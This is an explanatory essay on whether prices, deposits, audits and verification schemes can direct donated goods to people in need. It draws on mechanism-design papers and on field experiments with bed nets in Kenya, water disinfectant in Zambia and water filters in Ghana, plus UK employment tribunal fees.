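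*Efficiency* (2010), an essay on hard cases for economic efficiency, describes Fred, a dying man who needs a bottle of water and has only $100. The water is worth $10,000 to another man, Bill, so Bill should get it if we compare dollar values. But if Fred snatches the bottle, he won't sell it for less than $50,000, so by the same comparison he should keep it. The essay traces the contradiction to the difference between what Fred can pay for the water and what he would accept to give it up.

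A charity could try to get round the cash limit by asking how much money each claimant would accept in place of the item. Claimants would be tempted to exaggerate, but suppose they answered truthfully. If Ana's need were 400, she would name $100 and come first. With her original need of 120, she would name $30 and come last, because the amount she names is still her need divided by her λ.

Loans and payment by instalments have a similar weakness. They would let Ana bid more than $20, but each repayment would still come out of her money for food and rent. Credit might lower her λ a little, though, because someone who can spread a bill over a year need not skip meals in the week it arrives. Dworczak and colleagues trace the idea that spending a dollar is a greater sacrifice for the poor to limits on what they can borrow.

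### Can the giver compare needs at all?

Some economists would object that the charity has no basis for calling Dora's need greater than Ben's, because the two make the same choices from every set of offers, and a person's choices are the usual evidence for what they want. Dworczak and colleagues themselves say that the value of money has no meaning when one considers only individual preferences, because the ratio describes those preferences completely. On this view, the charity hasn't overlooked anything about Dora.

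However, a charity that accepts this objection also loses the usual reason for maximising the total of the bids. Adding up dollar values compares people, since it counts a dollar as equally important to Ana and to Ben. Without such comparisons, the charity can ask only whether some change would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That test can support letting Ben have the item, because he would pay more for it than Ana would accept to give it up, but it can't settle whether he should pay Ana, pay the charity or pay nothing.

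A giver can also use λ without believing that wellbeing has a natural unit. Dworczak and colleagues show that their model works equally well if λ is a moral weight. A charity can decide that a dollar for a homeless person counts four times as much as a dollar for someone with a steady income, but it still can't tell from the bids which weight applies to whom.

People who believe wellbeing can be measured in common units need evidence from outside the market. Bar-Gill uses happiness surveys to choose his curve, and assumes that the curve is the same for everyone. That assumption will be wrong for some people, but a charity can often manage with rough comparisons. A nurse who sees one person with frostbite and another who finds his hallway draughty can judge who needs a coat more without asking either to bid.

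### The dispute over willingness to pay

In the late 1970s the American legal scholar Richard Posner argued that judges should choose the legal rules that maximise wealth. He defined wealth as the value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for things or, if they already owned them, what they would demand to sell them. Many critics replied that maximising wealth was not worth pursuing for its own sake.

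Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, imagines that Derek, who is poor and ill, owns a book that is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it on the chance that he might read it one day. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensation, wealth in Posner's sense rises by $1. But Derek has lost something he loves, and Amartya has gained almost nothing. Dworkin concludes that the increase in wealth is not an improvement in any respect, so it does not offset any of Derek's loss.

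Posner argued that people would consent in advance to rules that maximise wealth, because most could expect to be better off over time. The argument is less persuasive to someone who starts poor and can expect to be outbid repeatedly. Posner later argued more modestly that judges could pursue wealth maximisation while legislatures dealt with the distribution of income. That division of labour is of little use to a charity with one coat to give away and no power to tax. Dworczak and colleagues study designers in this position, who control a single market and must take the existing inequality as given.

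A stronger defence of the highest bid is that Ana herself would rather have Ben's money than the item. If the charity gave her the item, Ben could offer her $50 for it. With her need back at 120, she would gain 4 × 50 − 120 = 80 by selling, and Ben would still gain 15. Reuter and Groh argue more generally that whenever an item goes to someone other than the person willing to pay most, those two could both gain from a sale. A charity that insisted on Ana keeping the item would deny her something she wanted more. But this argument depends on Ana receiving the $50, and in the auction Ben pays the charity, so Ana gets neither the item nor the money.

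Willingness to pay can mislead even when everyone is equally rich. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Willingness to Pay Versus Welfare* that people may not pay for all the benefits they receive, and may pay for things that don't improve their lives. The second problem matters more to a giver who wants to rank claimants by need. An honest bid reflects what a claimant expects from the item, so someone who wrongly believes that a medicine will cure him may outbid someone it would help.

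Bar-Gill takes a position between Posner and his critics. He treats willingness to pay as a stand-in for wellbeing, and argues that how well it works depends on who bears the cost. When the people who benefit from a policy also pay for it, he thinks their individual willingness to pay is a good guide. Suppose a regulator requires a safety feature that makes a cheap product more expensive. Poor customers may prefer to spend the extra money on food or rent, and ignoring this would harm them. Bar-Gill calculates that if the regulator used the whole population's average willingness to pay, it could make someone at the 30th percentile of wealth pay up to about nine times what the feature was worth to him.

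Bar-Gill finds that individual willingness to pay favours the rich without good reason when other people bear the cost, as taxpayers do for schools. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values an hour saved by air and high-speed rail passengers more than one saved by bus passengers, because bus passengers have lower incomes. For benefits that nearly everyone wants, such as a lower risk of death, Bar-Gill recommends using the same average value for rich and poor. A programme that saves 2,000 poor people then ranks above one that saves 1,000 rich people, whatever each group would have paid. He also warns that decisions based on individual willingness to pay can widen the gap in wealth by favouring the rich, which makes later bids even less informative.

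A donated coat is like the school because the claimants didn't pay to provide it. Charging $50 for it doesn't change this, since the $50 is not what the coat costs to supply. Ana's refusal to pay $50 shows that she has better uses for the money, but it is no evidence that Ben would gain more from a free coat.

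## How to set a deposit or stake, and whom it shuts out

A fee favours people who can easily spare the money, whereas a deposit should cost honest claimants little or nothing. Every claimant hands over a sum, and the giver checks the claims. Anyone whose claim holds up gets the money back, and a liar risks losing all of it.

A deposit works only as well as the check behind it. To pick out honest claimants, the check must reject false claims more often than true ones. Suppose the charity instead rejected half of all claims at random and kept their $80 deposits. Ben would expect 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 0 from claiming, so he would break even. Ana, even if she had the cash, would expect 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 4 × 80 = −100 and would stay away. With a random check, the deposit is just a fee charged to rejected claimants, and like other fees it ranks claimants by willingness to pay.

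### The smallest deposit that deters a lie

Suppose, as an illustration, that the charity reserves the item for people with a need of at least 100. Ana can truthfully claim it, but Ben and Cara can't. A check catches a false claim with probability q. A caught liar gets nothing and loses the deposit D, while a successful liar gets the item, which is worth g to him, and his money back. If his value of money is λ, a lie brings him on average

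(1 − q)g − qλD.

He has no reason to lie if this is zero or less, which requires

D ≥ (1 − q)g / (qλ).

Since g/λ is the liar's willingness to pay, the deposit must equal his willingness to pay multiplied by his odds of escaping, (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.5 the odds are even, so it takes $80 to deter Ben and $50 to deter Cara. Ben requires the larger deposit because he minds losing money less, even though Cara would gain more from the item. The charity doesn't know who might lie, so it has to ask everyone for $80. The deposit that everyone must pay, including Ana, is usually the amount needed to deter the richest potential liar.

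Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, derives the same condition in dollars and solves it for the audit rate. If a successful lie brings an extra Δ dollars and a caught liar pays a sanction of p, the giver must check high claims with a probability of at least Δ/(Δ + p). For Ben, Δ and p are both $80, so this minimum is one half. A giver who takes larger deposits can therefore check less often.

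### What an honest claimant risks

Now suppose the check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest claims, and raising the deposit costs a claimant 2 per cent of it in interest or lost earnings. Ana has a 95 per cent chance of getting the item, which is worth 0.95 × 120 = 114 to her. The 5 per cent chance of losing her $80 deposit subtracts 0.05 × 4 × 80 = 16, and raising the money subtracts another 0.02 × 4 × 80 = 6.4. Claiming is still worth about 92 to her, compared with 120 for the item itself.

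An $80 fee would cost her 320 units, far more than she would gain from the item. The deposit costs her only 7 per cent of that, because she nearly always gets the money back. The best argument for deposits is that a claimant's poverty barely affects whether an honest claim is worth making, even though it would determine whether a fee was worth paying.

But Ana has only $20. She would gladly post the deposit if she could, so the charity would learn nothing about her need or her honesty from her absence. The table shows how the deposit needed to deter Ben changes with the quality of the check, if the other two rates stay the same.

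| Chance of catching a lie | Deposit needed to deter Ben | Value of claiming to Ana, if she could raise the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20 | 108 |
| 50% | $80 | 92 |
| 25% | $240 | 47 |
| 10% | $720 | −88 |

Ana can pay the deposit herself only if the check catches at least four lies in five. If it catches one in ten, she would be better off not making a claim, even if someone lent her the money. A giver who saves on checks by raising the deposit passes part of the cost to honest people, and the poorest bear most of it.

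The argument for deposits also depends on how quickly the money comes back. A 2 per cent cost is plausible if a claimant waits a week for a refund and can borrow cheaply, but not if the review takes a year or the claimant can borrow only from a payday lender. The illustration understates the harm a wrongful rejection would do to Ana, because it keeps her λ constant. She must also trust the charity. If it keeps forfeited deposits, it gains from every honest claim it rejects, and a claimant may reasonably suspect that this affects its decisions. Sending the forfeited deposits to someone else would remove that motive.

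### Deposits scaled to wealth

The deposit needed falls as λ rises, so the charity could ask poor people for less. For a liar whose λ is 4 and who would gain the same 40 units as Ben, the formula gives a deposit of 0.5 × 40 / (0.5 × 4) = $10. Ana could afford that, and claiming would be worth about 111 to her.

The discount is smaller if the item is also worth more to poor liars. A false claimant with eight times Ben's λ and eight times his gain would need the same $80 deposit as Ben, just as Dora made the same bid.

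The charity also has to find out who is poor. If it takes people's word for it, Ben will call himself poor and post $10, and a false claim will be worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 17.5 to him. Suppose the charity adds a wealth check, and a claimant who fails either check loses both the item and the $10. The wealth check would have to catch Ben about 78 per cent of the time to deter him, so keeping the deposit affordable requires a second investigation that is more accurate than the first.

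Li (2021), in *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification*, works out the best scheme for an agency that allocates a scarce good to people with large or small budgets and can verify a budget at a cost. People who report a small budget receive more cash, pay less to enter a lottery for the good and face a higher tax if they resell it. Nobody gains by pretending to be rich, so the agency randomly inspects only those who report a small budget. If inspections are cheap, the agency helps the poor mainly with extra cash. As inspections become more expensive, it relies more on discounts, which attract only people who value the good, and eventually offers everyone the same terms.

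The cost of inspections matters in practice because Singapore's public housing agency received more than 47,000 applications in 2018, as Li notes, and checking an income can mean going through months of employment records. Li's scheme deals with cash limits but not with differences in λ, because it measures benefits in dollars.

The charity could instead take a small deposit and send a caught liar a bill for the rest. Ana would then need little cash in advance, and the bill would still deter Ben, who has plenty to lose. But this requires the power to collect debts, which a tax office has and a small charity usually lacks, and it doesn't deter liars who have no money or property to collect.

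### Which claims to check

A good enough check can replace the deposit. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study how to give away one item when the giver can't use payments but can learn any claimant's true value at a cost. They note that a government might ask towns to help pay for a new hospital, but that this would defeat the purpose if the hospital was partly meant to serve the poor.

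The best rule in their model has one favoured claimant and a threshold. If nobody else reports a value above the threshold, the favoured claimant gets the item and the giver checks no one. Otherwise, the giver checks whoever reported the highest value. That person gets the item if the report is true, and someone else gets it if it is false.

Suppose the charity thinks each need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200, and that a check uses up 9 units of wellbeing. The formula sets the threshold report t* so that the area under the cumulative distribution from zero to t* equals the wellbeing a check uses up. Here t*²/400 = 9, so t* = 60. If Ben is the favoured claimant, Ana's report of 120 exceeds 60, so the charity checks her and gives her the item for a net gain of 111, compared with the lottery's 70. If Ana is the favoured claimant, she gets the item without a check, because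 Ben and Cara both report less than 60.

Claimants lose nothing by reporting honestly under this rule. An exaggerated report can win only if it is the highest, and then the charity checks it. The favoured claimant can't gain by exaggerating either, because he already gets the item when the other reports are low. Ana's $20 doesn't affect the outcome. But to save on checks, the item sometimes goes to someone with less need. If Ana's need were 55 and Ben's were 40, Ben would get the item if he were the favoured claimant.

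The favoured claimant is the one with the highest t* after subtracting the cost of checking them. All else equal, the giver should favour a claimant who is more expensive to check, who is likely to have greater need, or whose need is less uncertain. This protects people whose circumstances are hard to document, though it may seem unfair to the others. Still, in an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, the favoured claimant wins only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, because a rival nearly always clears the threshold.

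Their model assumes that checks are always right, cost the claimant nothing and happen before the giver hands over the item. If the giver can impose only a limited punishment on a recipient who lied, the choice of recipient depends more on chance. City University of Hong Kong's *Research Snapshots* describes another of Yunan Li's models, in which the best rule has two thresholds. When every report falls below the lower threshold, the giver picks the recipient at random and inspects nobody.

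Benefit agencies face the same choices with thousands of claims at a time. In the United States, Supplemental Security Income pays monthly cash to people who have less than $2,000 in countable assets and meet other requirements, but the agency that runs it can't verify every applicant. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to motivate a method for choosing how often to audit each level of claim. The method plans for the worst case by assuming that when applicants have several equally good responses to the audit policy, they choose the one that hurts the agency most.

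In their model, people entitled to small payments lie, while those entitled to larger ones tell the truth because they would gain less from lying. Larger penalties and cheaper audits never make matters worse, but this result depends on the assumption that an audit penalises only false reports. With even a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful rejection, larger penalties can drive out honest people, as the $720 deposit would drive out Ana.

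### Making a lie worth less

The giver can also reduce g, the gain from a successful lie. Halving it halves the deposit for any given check.

Ertemel applies this idea to a fund that can't cover every claim in full. Each claimant has a certified basic claim and may also claim a supplement that takes work to verify. Trusts that compensate people harmed by asbestos divide claims similarly, offering scheduled payments based on standard criteria and individual reviews of further factors.

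Suppose three households each have a certified loss of $100, any of them may claim up to $300, and the fund holds $400. If one household claims $300 and the others claim $100, a proportional rule gives it $240 and the others $80 each. It would have received $100 by making the basic claim, because three basic claims total only $300, so it gains $140 from the false claim. The *constrained equal awards* rule gives every household the same amount, except that none receives more than it claims. Under this rule, the household making the false claim would receive $200 and the others $100 each, so it would gain only $100. If a caught liar pays a $100 sanction, the fund must audit the large claim at least 58 per cent of the time under the proportional rule to remove the incentive to lie, but only half the time under equal awards.

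Ertemel proves that the equal awards rule needs the fewest audits of any rule that treats equal claims equally, never pays anyone more than they claim, and pays out as much of the fund as the claims allow. But a household with a real $300 loss gets $40 less than it would under the proportional rule, so a giver who cares most about large needs may prefer to pay for extra audits. The proof assumes that claims come in only two sizes and that audits are always right.

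It also matters whether claims are audited together or separately. In another of Ertemel's examples, two people with true claims of $1 can each claim $3 from a fund of $4, and a caught liar pays $1. If the fund tosses a separate coin to decide whether to audit each high claim, a liar whose rival also lies expects $1.25, compared with $1 for being honest, because catching only the rival leaves more money for the liar who escapes. If a single coin toss decides whether to audit both or neither, that liar expects $1, the same as for being honest.

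Sharp cut-offs also reward lying, because a small exaggeration can get someone a flat. When a sizeable share of applicants will get a flat, Li and Qiu would therefore draw lots only among those near the cut-off, so the most deserving still get one.

### When proof costs money

A demand for documents works like a small deposit that nobody gets back. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies claimants who divide an estate too small to cover all their claims. Each claimant spends some amount per dollar to prove the true part of a claim, and at least as much per dollar to support a false part. Honesty pays if proving a true dollar never costs more than it adds to the award and supporting a false dollar never costs less than it adds.

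The proportional rule fails this test whenever honest proof costs anything. Suppose two people claim $100 and $1 from an estate of $100. The last dollar of the large claim adds only about one cent to the award, so if each dollar costs two cents to prove, the claimant does better by asking for less than he is owed. An extra dollar claimed by the person with the small claim, however, can add almost a dollar to that person's award. To deter exaggeration, each false dollar claimed must therefore cost almost a dollar, and a court that demands enough evidence to make false claims that expensive will usually raise the cost of honest proof as well.

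Zumer and colleagues find that a rule related to one in the Talmud works across the widest range of costs. With two claimants, it keeps both honest if true claims cost at most 50 cents per dollar to prove and false ones cost at least 50 cents. With N claimants, the limit for true claims falls to 1/N, or one cent per dollar for a hundred people. Honest claimants still pay for their own proof. If two people are each owed $80 from a $100 estate and proof costs 10 cents per dollar, they spend a total of $16 proving their claims.

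Claimants may also not know their need until they pay to investigate it. *Don't look now* (2026) argues that the US programme for replacing lead water pipes punishes discovery by paying for documented need. It proposes estimating each state's need from random audits instead. Suppose a state lists 1,000 pipes as lead and 5,000 as unknown, and leaves 4,000 off its filing. If audits find that 90, 20 and 10 per cent of the pipes in these groups are lead, the estimate is 900 + 1,000 + 400 = 2,300 lead pipes. Relabelling pipes doesn't change the expected total, because the audits measure the share of lead pipes in each group after relabelling. The method suits a giver dividing money between large groups, but not a charity deciding which of three people needs a coat.

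### Bail, message bonds and blockchain disputes

The best-known deposit is cash bail. An American court may release a defendant before trial if he deposits money, which he gets back if he attends his hearings. The stake is meant to give him a reason to return and to show which defendants intend to. *The Price of Freedom* (Human Rights Watch, 2010) examined people arrested in New York City in 2008 on charges below felony level whose bail was $1,000 or less. At their first hearing, 87 per cent could not pay and went to jail. The court learned that they had no cash to hand, but it learned little about whether they would have returned.

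Defendants with enough savings to post bail get their deposit back, but many others pay a bail bond company a non-refundable fee, typically about 10 per cent of the bail. Those who can't pay the fee stay in jail, which can also make a conviction more likely. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient bail judges. For defendants whose release depended on the judge, going free lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer pleaded guilty.

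Cash bail may also do little to bring defendants back to court. In 2018 Philadelphia's chief prosecutor stopped asking for it for many lesser offences. Ouss and Stevenson (2023), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, found no evidence that defendants missed court more often as a result. This is evidence against small bail amounts for minor charges, but it doesn't settle how a large stake affects a rich defendant with the means to flee.

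Message bonds are much smaller. Under an *attention bond*, a stranger emailing someone puts up a few cents, which the recipient can keep if the message was a waste of time. Willingness to post the bond should reveal whether the sender expects the recipient to welcome the message. In Bonded Sender, a cruder version that Microsoft adopted for Hotmail in 2004, bulk senders posted a bond and lost part of it if too many recipients complained.

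Suppose each message requires a 5-cent bond, recipients keep one bond in ten, and a spammer earns a tenth of a cent per message. He forfeits half a cent per message on average, five times what he earns, and he would need $50,000 in advance to send a million messages. Someone writing to a prospective landlord risks only 5 cents. Poverty hardly matters for a single message, but a tenants' association with 100,000 members would have to put up $5,000 to send them a newsletter, even if they all wanted to read it.

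*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to online advertising. The platform audits some advertisers after the auction and fines them according to the harm they do to others. The fine doesn't depend on the bid, so advertisers who take part still bid honestly, while the more harmful ones may stay away. A platform that audits one advertiser in ten must make each fine ten times as large to have the same average effect as auditing everyone. Small advertisers would struggle to raise that sum if the platform demanded it as a deposit. Parker and colleagues estimate a benefit of $1–10 million a month for political advertisements on one large platform, using simulations based on posts and user-written fact-checks on X. They call this estimate illustrative, and it doesn't come from a system in which anyone posted a stake.

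Blockchain networks use far larger stakes. Arbitrum processes transactions separately from the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it. Anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, and someone who disagrees can post a bond on a different result. The software narrows the dispute to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum can check, and the losing side forfeits its bond. When Arbitrum opened this process to the public in February 2025, it set the bond for proposing a result at 3,600 ether, then worth more than $9 million.

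The formula assumes that a caught liar gains nothing, so it suggests a small deposit when the check almost never fails. On Arbitrum, however, a false claim can delay other people's withdrawals until the dispute ends. If the delay is worth d to the attacker, even a perfect check needs a deposit of at least d/λ. The high bond discourages such attacks, but it also keeps out anyone with a correct result and less than $9 million. When Optimism, a rival network, opened its own system in 2024, it set the first bond at 0.08 ether, a few hundred dollars at the time, and required a larger one at each further step in a dispute. An honest participant whose opponent gives up early never has to post the larger bonds.

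Arbitrum also lets people pool their money to post a bond. Contributors can verify the result themselves, so backing a correct one carries little risk. Similarly, a social worker who knew Ana's circumstances could put up the $80 for her. But a charity that trusted the social worker's judgement could ask the social worker about Ana's need instead of requiring a deposit.

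## How to test whether those who pay are those in need

How well a price selects for need depends on how much claimants differ in their need and in how much they value money, and on whether the two are correlated. A charity rarely knows this in advance, but it can try different prices and see who pays at each price.

The charity should set the price at random, for example by drawing lots among its branches. If it charged more in richer districts, it couldn't tell whether its buyers differed because of the price or because of where they lived. It should also measure need in a way that doesn't depend on payment, such as a blood test or a nurse's visit, ideally before anyone hears the price. It can then compare the average need of the people who take the good at each price with that of everyone who could have taken it.

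### What sales and use leave out

Sales figures can't replace a measure of need, because two towns with different needs can have the same sales. Suppose each town has equal numbers of three kinds of people. In the first town, they are like Ana, Ben and Cara, who would pay $30, $80 and $50. In the second, they would pay the same amounts, but λ is 1 for everyone and nobody is short of cash, so their needs are 30, 80 and 50.

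| Price | Share who buy, in either town | Average need of buyers, first town | Average need of buyers, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100% | 70 | 53 |
| $35 | 67% | 45 | 65 |
| $60 | 33% | 40 | 80 |

The sales figures are the same in both towns. But as the price rises, the buyers become less needy in the first town and needier in the second.

Charities that sell health products often check whether buyers use them, because an unused mosquito net protects nobody. But use also depends on people's routines. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2007) describes a woman who is so busy with chores when she fetches water that she finds it hard to add disinfectant at the right moment. Her children may be in more danger than those of a neighbour who has time to add it every day.

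A higher price can also increase use without changing who buys, because people may use something to avoid feeling that they wasted their money. Economists call this a *sunk-cost effect*. To separate it from selection, researchers can surprise some buyers with a discount after they have agreed to the price. Any difference in use between buyers who agreed to the same price but paid different amounts must then come from what they paid. A difference between buyers who paid the same amount but had agreed to different prices points to selection.

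### Bed nets in Kenya

Aid organisations have long disagreed about whether to give away insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria, or charge a small price for them. Supporters of charging argued that a price would direct the nets to people who needed them and would use them. Cohen and Dupas tested this in 2007 at 20 rural prenatal clinics in western Kenya (*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, 2010).

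The researchers assigned the clinics to prices at random. Five gave nets away, five charged 10 Kenyan shillings ($0.15), three charged 20 ($0.30) and three charged 40 ($0.60). The other four clinics received no nets and were the control group. Even the highest price covered only a tenth of the cost of a net.

To measure need, surveyors visited the clinics on random days and tested the haemoglobin of the 545 women who came for check-ups. Repeated malaria infections reduce haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood. A woman with anaemia, or too little haemoglobin, has therefore probably been more exposed to malaria or is less resistant to it. At the control clinics, 69 per cent of women had at least moderate anaemia.

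| Price of a net | Share of women who took one | Share of those women with anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 99% | 51% |
| 10 shillings | about 92% | 60% |
| 20 shillings | about 82% | 61% |
| 40 shillings | about 40% | 64% |

Demand was about 60 percentage points lower at clinics charging 40 shillings than at those giving nets away. Some accounts instead give a fall of 75 per cent, and J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?*, a summary from a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives both figures. The larger figure is an estimate for a price of 50 shillings ($0.75), at which pregnant women in the region could then buy nets from another programme. No clinic in the experiment charged that much, so Cohen and Dupas fitted a straight line to their results. The line drops by 1.5 percentage points per shilling, or 75 points at 50 shillings. Because almost everyone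 took a free net, this is nearly the same as a fall of 75 per cent. The abstract of Cohen and Dupas's 2008 working paper gives this estimate, while the abstract of the published article gives the measured fall at 40 shillings.

The straight line may understate the fall, since demand dropped faster at higher prices. If demand had kept falling as fast as it did between 20 and 40 shillings, it would have been down by about 82 points at 50 shillings. In the clinics' own records, sales fell by about 80 per cent at 40 shillings, from 41 nets a week to 9. The survey of individual women is a better guide, because the clinics' sales also depended on how many women visited, and the records omit one of the three clinics that charged 40 shillings. Four of the eleven clinics that charged for nets also sold some to people outside the programme.

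Women who paid for a net were no sicker than women at the control clinics, which are the fairer comparison because they had no nets to attract anyone. The last column of the table shows that anaemia was more common among women who paid 40 shillings than among those who got a free net, but free nets also changed who came to the clinic. More of the women at the clinics with free nets were on a repeat visit. Cohen and Dupas suspect that the offer brought them back early, while they were still benefiting from the iron supplements and malaria treatment they had received before.

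This part of the test was weak at the highest price, where the researchers had blood results for only 28 buyers. Their figure for anaemia among these women has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, so the price could have selected for or against need without the experiment detecting it. A high price leaves few buyers to study in any trial of this kind, so a charity planning one should assign extra branches to its highest price.

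If the 40-shilling price was neutral, it deterred anaemic women at the same rate as everyone else, and about 60 per cent of them went without a net. Cohen and Dupas also found signs that the women who paid were wealthier. Compared with women at the control clinics, those who paid 40 shillings were more likely to be able to read Swahili and less likely to have walked to the clinic, and those who took transport had spent more on it. Buyers were also more likely to be wearing shoes and to own animals, although these differences could be due to chance.

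Paying didn't clearly affect whether women used their nets. Researchers visited 226 of them at home a few weeks later, and 62 per cent were using the net, with no consistent pattern by price. Many of the others were waiting for the baby to be born or for an old net to wear out, so their not using the new net was weak evidence that they didn't need it. At the clinics that charged, some women who had already put their money on the counter drew an envelope that could contain a discount. Those whose discount made the net free were about as likely to use it as those who paid, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

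Nets also protect neighbours by killing mosquitoes, so the total number in use matters as well as who has them. About 65 per cent of women at the free clinics were using a net from the programme, compared with 15 per cent at the clinics charging 40 shillings. Cohen and Dupas estimated that free nets would save more children's lives under all nine sets of assumptions they considered. Under some of these, charging 40 shillings cost slightly less per life saved, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference.

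### Water disinfectant in Zambia

A higher price did select for a certain kind of buyer in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia. Ashraf and colleagues studied Clorin, a cheap chlorine solution that kills germs in drinking water. Marketers visited about 1,000 households in poor areas and offered each a single bottle at a random price between 300 and 800 kwacha, when shops charged about 800 kwacha ($0.25). Nearly 80 per cent of households bought a bottle at the lowest price and about half at the highest. Every buyer then opened an envelope containing a discount, which made the bottle free for 40 per cent of them.

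About two weeks later, surveyors asked whether the household's drinking water contained Clorin and tested it for chlorine. Buyers were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to be using Clorin in their water for every extra 100 kwacha they had agreed to pay. The amount they actually paid after the discount made no consistent difference, so the higher price worked by selecting people who would use the product this way. Adjusting for household characteristics such as wealth and schooling reduced the effect by only about a tenth, so a charity couldn't have found the same people from a census.

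People who didn't put Clorin in their water seem to have cleaned with it. Ashraf and colleagues later interviewed 49 women who used Clorin, and estimated that they used 38 per cent of it for washing clothes, cleaning toilets and other chores. Cohen and Dupas suggest that some buyers were instead saving the bottle for the next illness or cholera outbreak. Few can have stored it for long, because surveyors who returned about six weeks after the sale found the bottle empty or gone in more than 80 per cent of homes.

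Charging may select likely users without selecting those in need. Diarrhoea is especially dangerous to young children, so Ashraf and colleagues checked whether families with more children under five, or families headed by a pregnant woman, would pay more for Clorin. They found no evidence of this, but they warn that their survey was not designed to measure how much each family's health could improve.

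They also found no evidence that buyers at higher prices were richer or better educated, which is more encouraging for a charity that wants to charge. But most households could probably afford Clorin, since a week's cooking oil for a family of six cost six times as much as a bottle. The result may not hold for expensive goods.

J-PAL's *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* reports that a 10 per cent price increase reduced sales of Clorin by about 6.7 per cent and raised use among buyers by about 4 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about 3 per cent fewer households treated their water. A higher price might still protect more people overall if Clorin were scarce and the charity gave the unsold bottles to other families, but if the charity had plenty, charging more would only reduce the number of users.

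### Water filters in Ghana

A blood test shows how ill someone is, but the sickest person isn't always the one a good would help most. *Eliciting and utilizing willingness to pay* (Berry, Fischer and Guiteras, 2020) came closer to measuring need. It estimated how much clean-water technology helped people in northern Ghana who were willing to pay different amounts for it.

They used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, proposed in the 1960s. A family states the most it would pay for a filter, then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount it stated, the family buys the filter at that price. Otherwise, it can't buy one. A family that states $5 pays $3 if it draws $3, and gets no filter if it draws $7. As in a second-price auction, a family does best by stating the most it would really pay.

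Because the price is random, families who say they would pay the same amount don't all get a filter. Researchers can compare the health of those who get one with that of those who don't, to estimate the benefit at each level of willingness to pay. If the benefit rises with willingness to pay, charging a price directs filters to families who gain more from them.

The result depended on when the researchers measured it. In the short run, Berry and colleagues report, children had a third fewer cases of diarrhoea, and the benefit was similar whatever their families would have paid. Charging a price at that stage would have excluded families whose children gained as much as anyone's. After a year, families willing to pay more used the filter more and benefited more. In a 2018 version of the study, Berry and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the filter on average harmed families whose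 willingness to pay was below the median. This might happen if, for instance, people stopped taking other precautions and then stopped maintaining the filter.

Of the three experiments, this one gives the strongest support for charging, since a price would have favoured the families who benefited after a year. But the price might have selected people who would keep using a filter, rather than people whose water was most dangerous. Use had fallen most among families who were willing to pay little. If they stopped because they lacked the time or money to maintain their filters, a repair service might have helped them more than a price that kept them from getting a filter.

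The families' bids were also poor evidence of the filters' absolute worth. Berry and colleagues found that the bids implied a much lower value for better health than policymakers typically use. Either a high λ or a failure to anticipate the benefits would produce this result.

### Fees for employment claims in the UK

Governments rarely set fees for legal claims at random, so researchers have to learn what they can from sudden changes in the rules. Employment tribunals hear workers' complaints against their employers. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment on tribunal fees, workers could bring claims for free until the government introduced fees in 2013. The court struck down the fees in July 2017 after the trade union UNISON challenged them.

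If the fees had mainly deterred people with weak cases, the number of claims would have fallen and the share that succeeded would have risen. Claims did fall, and in *Unison, Regina (on The Application of) v Lord Chancellor* the court described the fall as "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" that many people must have found the fees unaffordable. But the success rate did not rise. Bryden and Salter (2017), in *Supreme Court gives tribunal fees the push*, conclude that the statistics don't support the argument that the fees weeded out weak claims.

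The government charged more for some types of claim, including those from women who said they had lost their jobs because of pregnancy. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, this higher fee was not correlated with the merits of a case and might deter strong claims as well as weak ones. Women brought a higher proportion of these claims, so the court also found the fees indirectly discriminatory.

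This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because anything else that changed after 2013 could also have affected the number and quality of claims. Success rates are also an imperfect measure, because if employers settle the strongest claims early, tribunals may hear mostly doubtful ones, however well the fee deters weak claims. Winning a case shows that the claim was valid, but not how much the worker needed the remedy. A well-paid manager can have a stronger case than a cleaner who would be evicted without her unpaid wages.

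Some workers also had good reason not to bring a claim even if they could afford the fee. According to Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), only half of the claimants who won an award received it in full, and about a third received nothing. Some claimants wanted something other than money, such as regular breaks at work. Someone with an excellent case for a small sum might sensibly drop it rather than pay a fee and risk never collecting the award.

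### Telling low need from lack of cash

People who decline to pay may have little need, too little cash or more urgent uses for their money, and their refusal looks the same in a price experiment. Cohen and Dupas think that many of the Kenyan women couldn't raise the money, since they knew about the nets and used them about as much when they were free as when they weren't. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Women on their first visit were slightly more sensitive to the price than the whole group. Cohen and Dupas suggest that some women learned about the nets on that visit and brought the money to the next one.

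The marketers in Zambia dealt with part of this problem by offering to return later if a household wanted to buy but had no cash on hand. A charity could test for cash shortages by giving a random half of claimants a week's notice or a small loan. If more people buy in that half than in the other, a shortage of cash stopped at least some people in the other half from buying.

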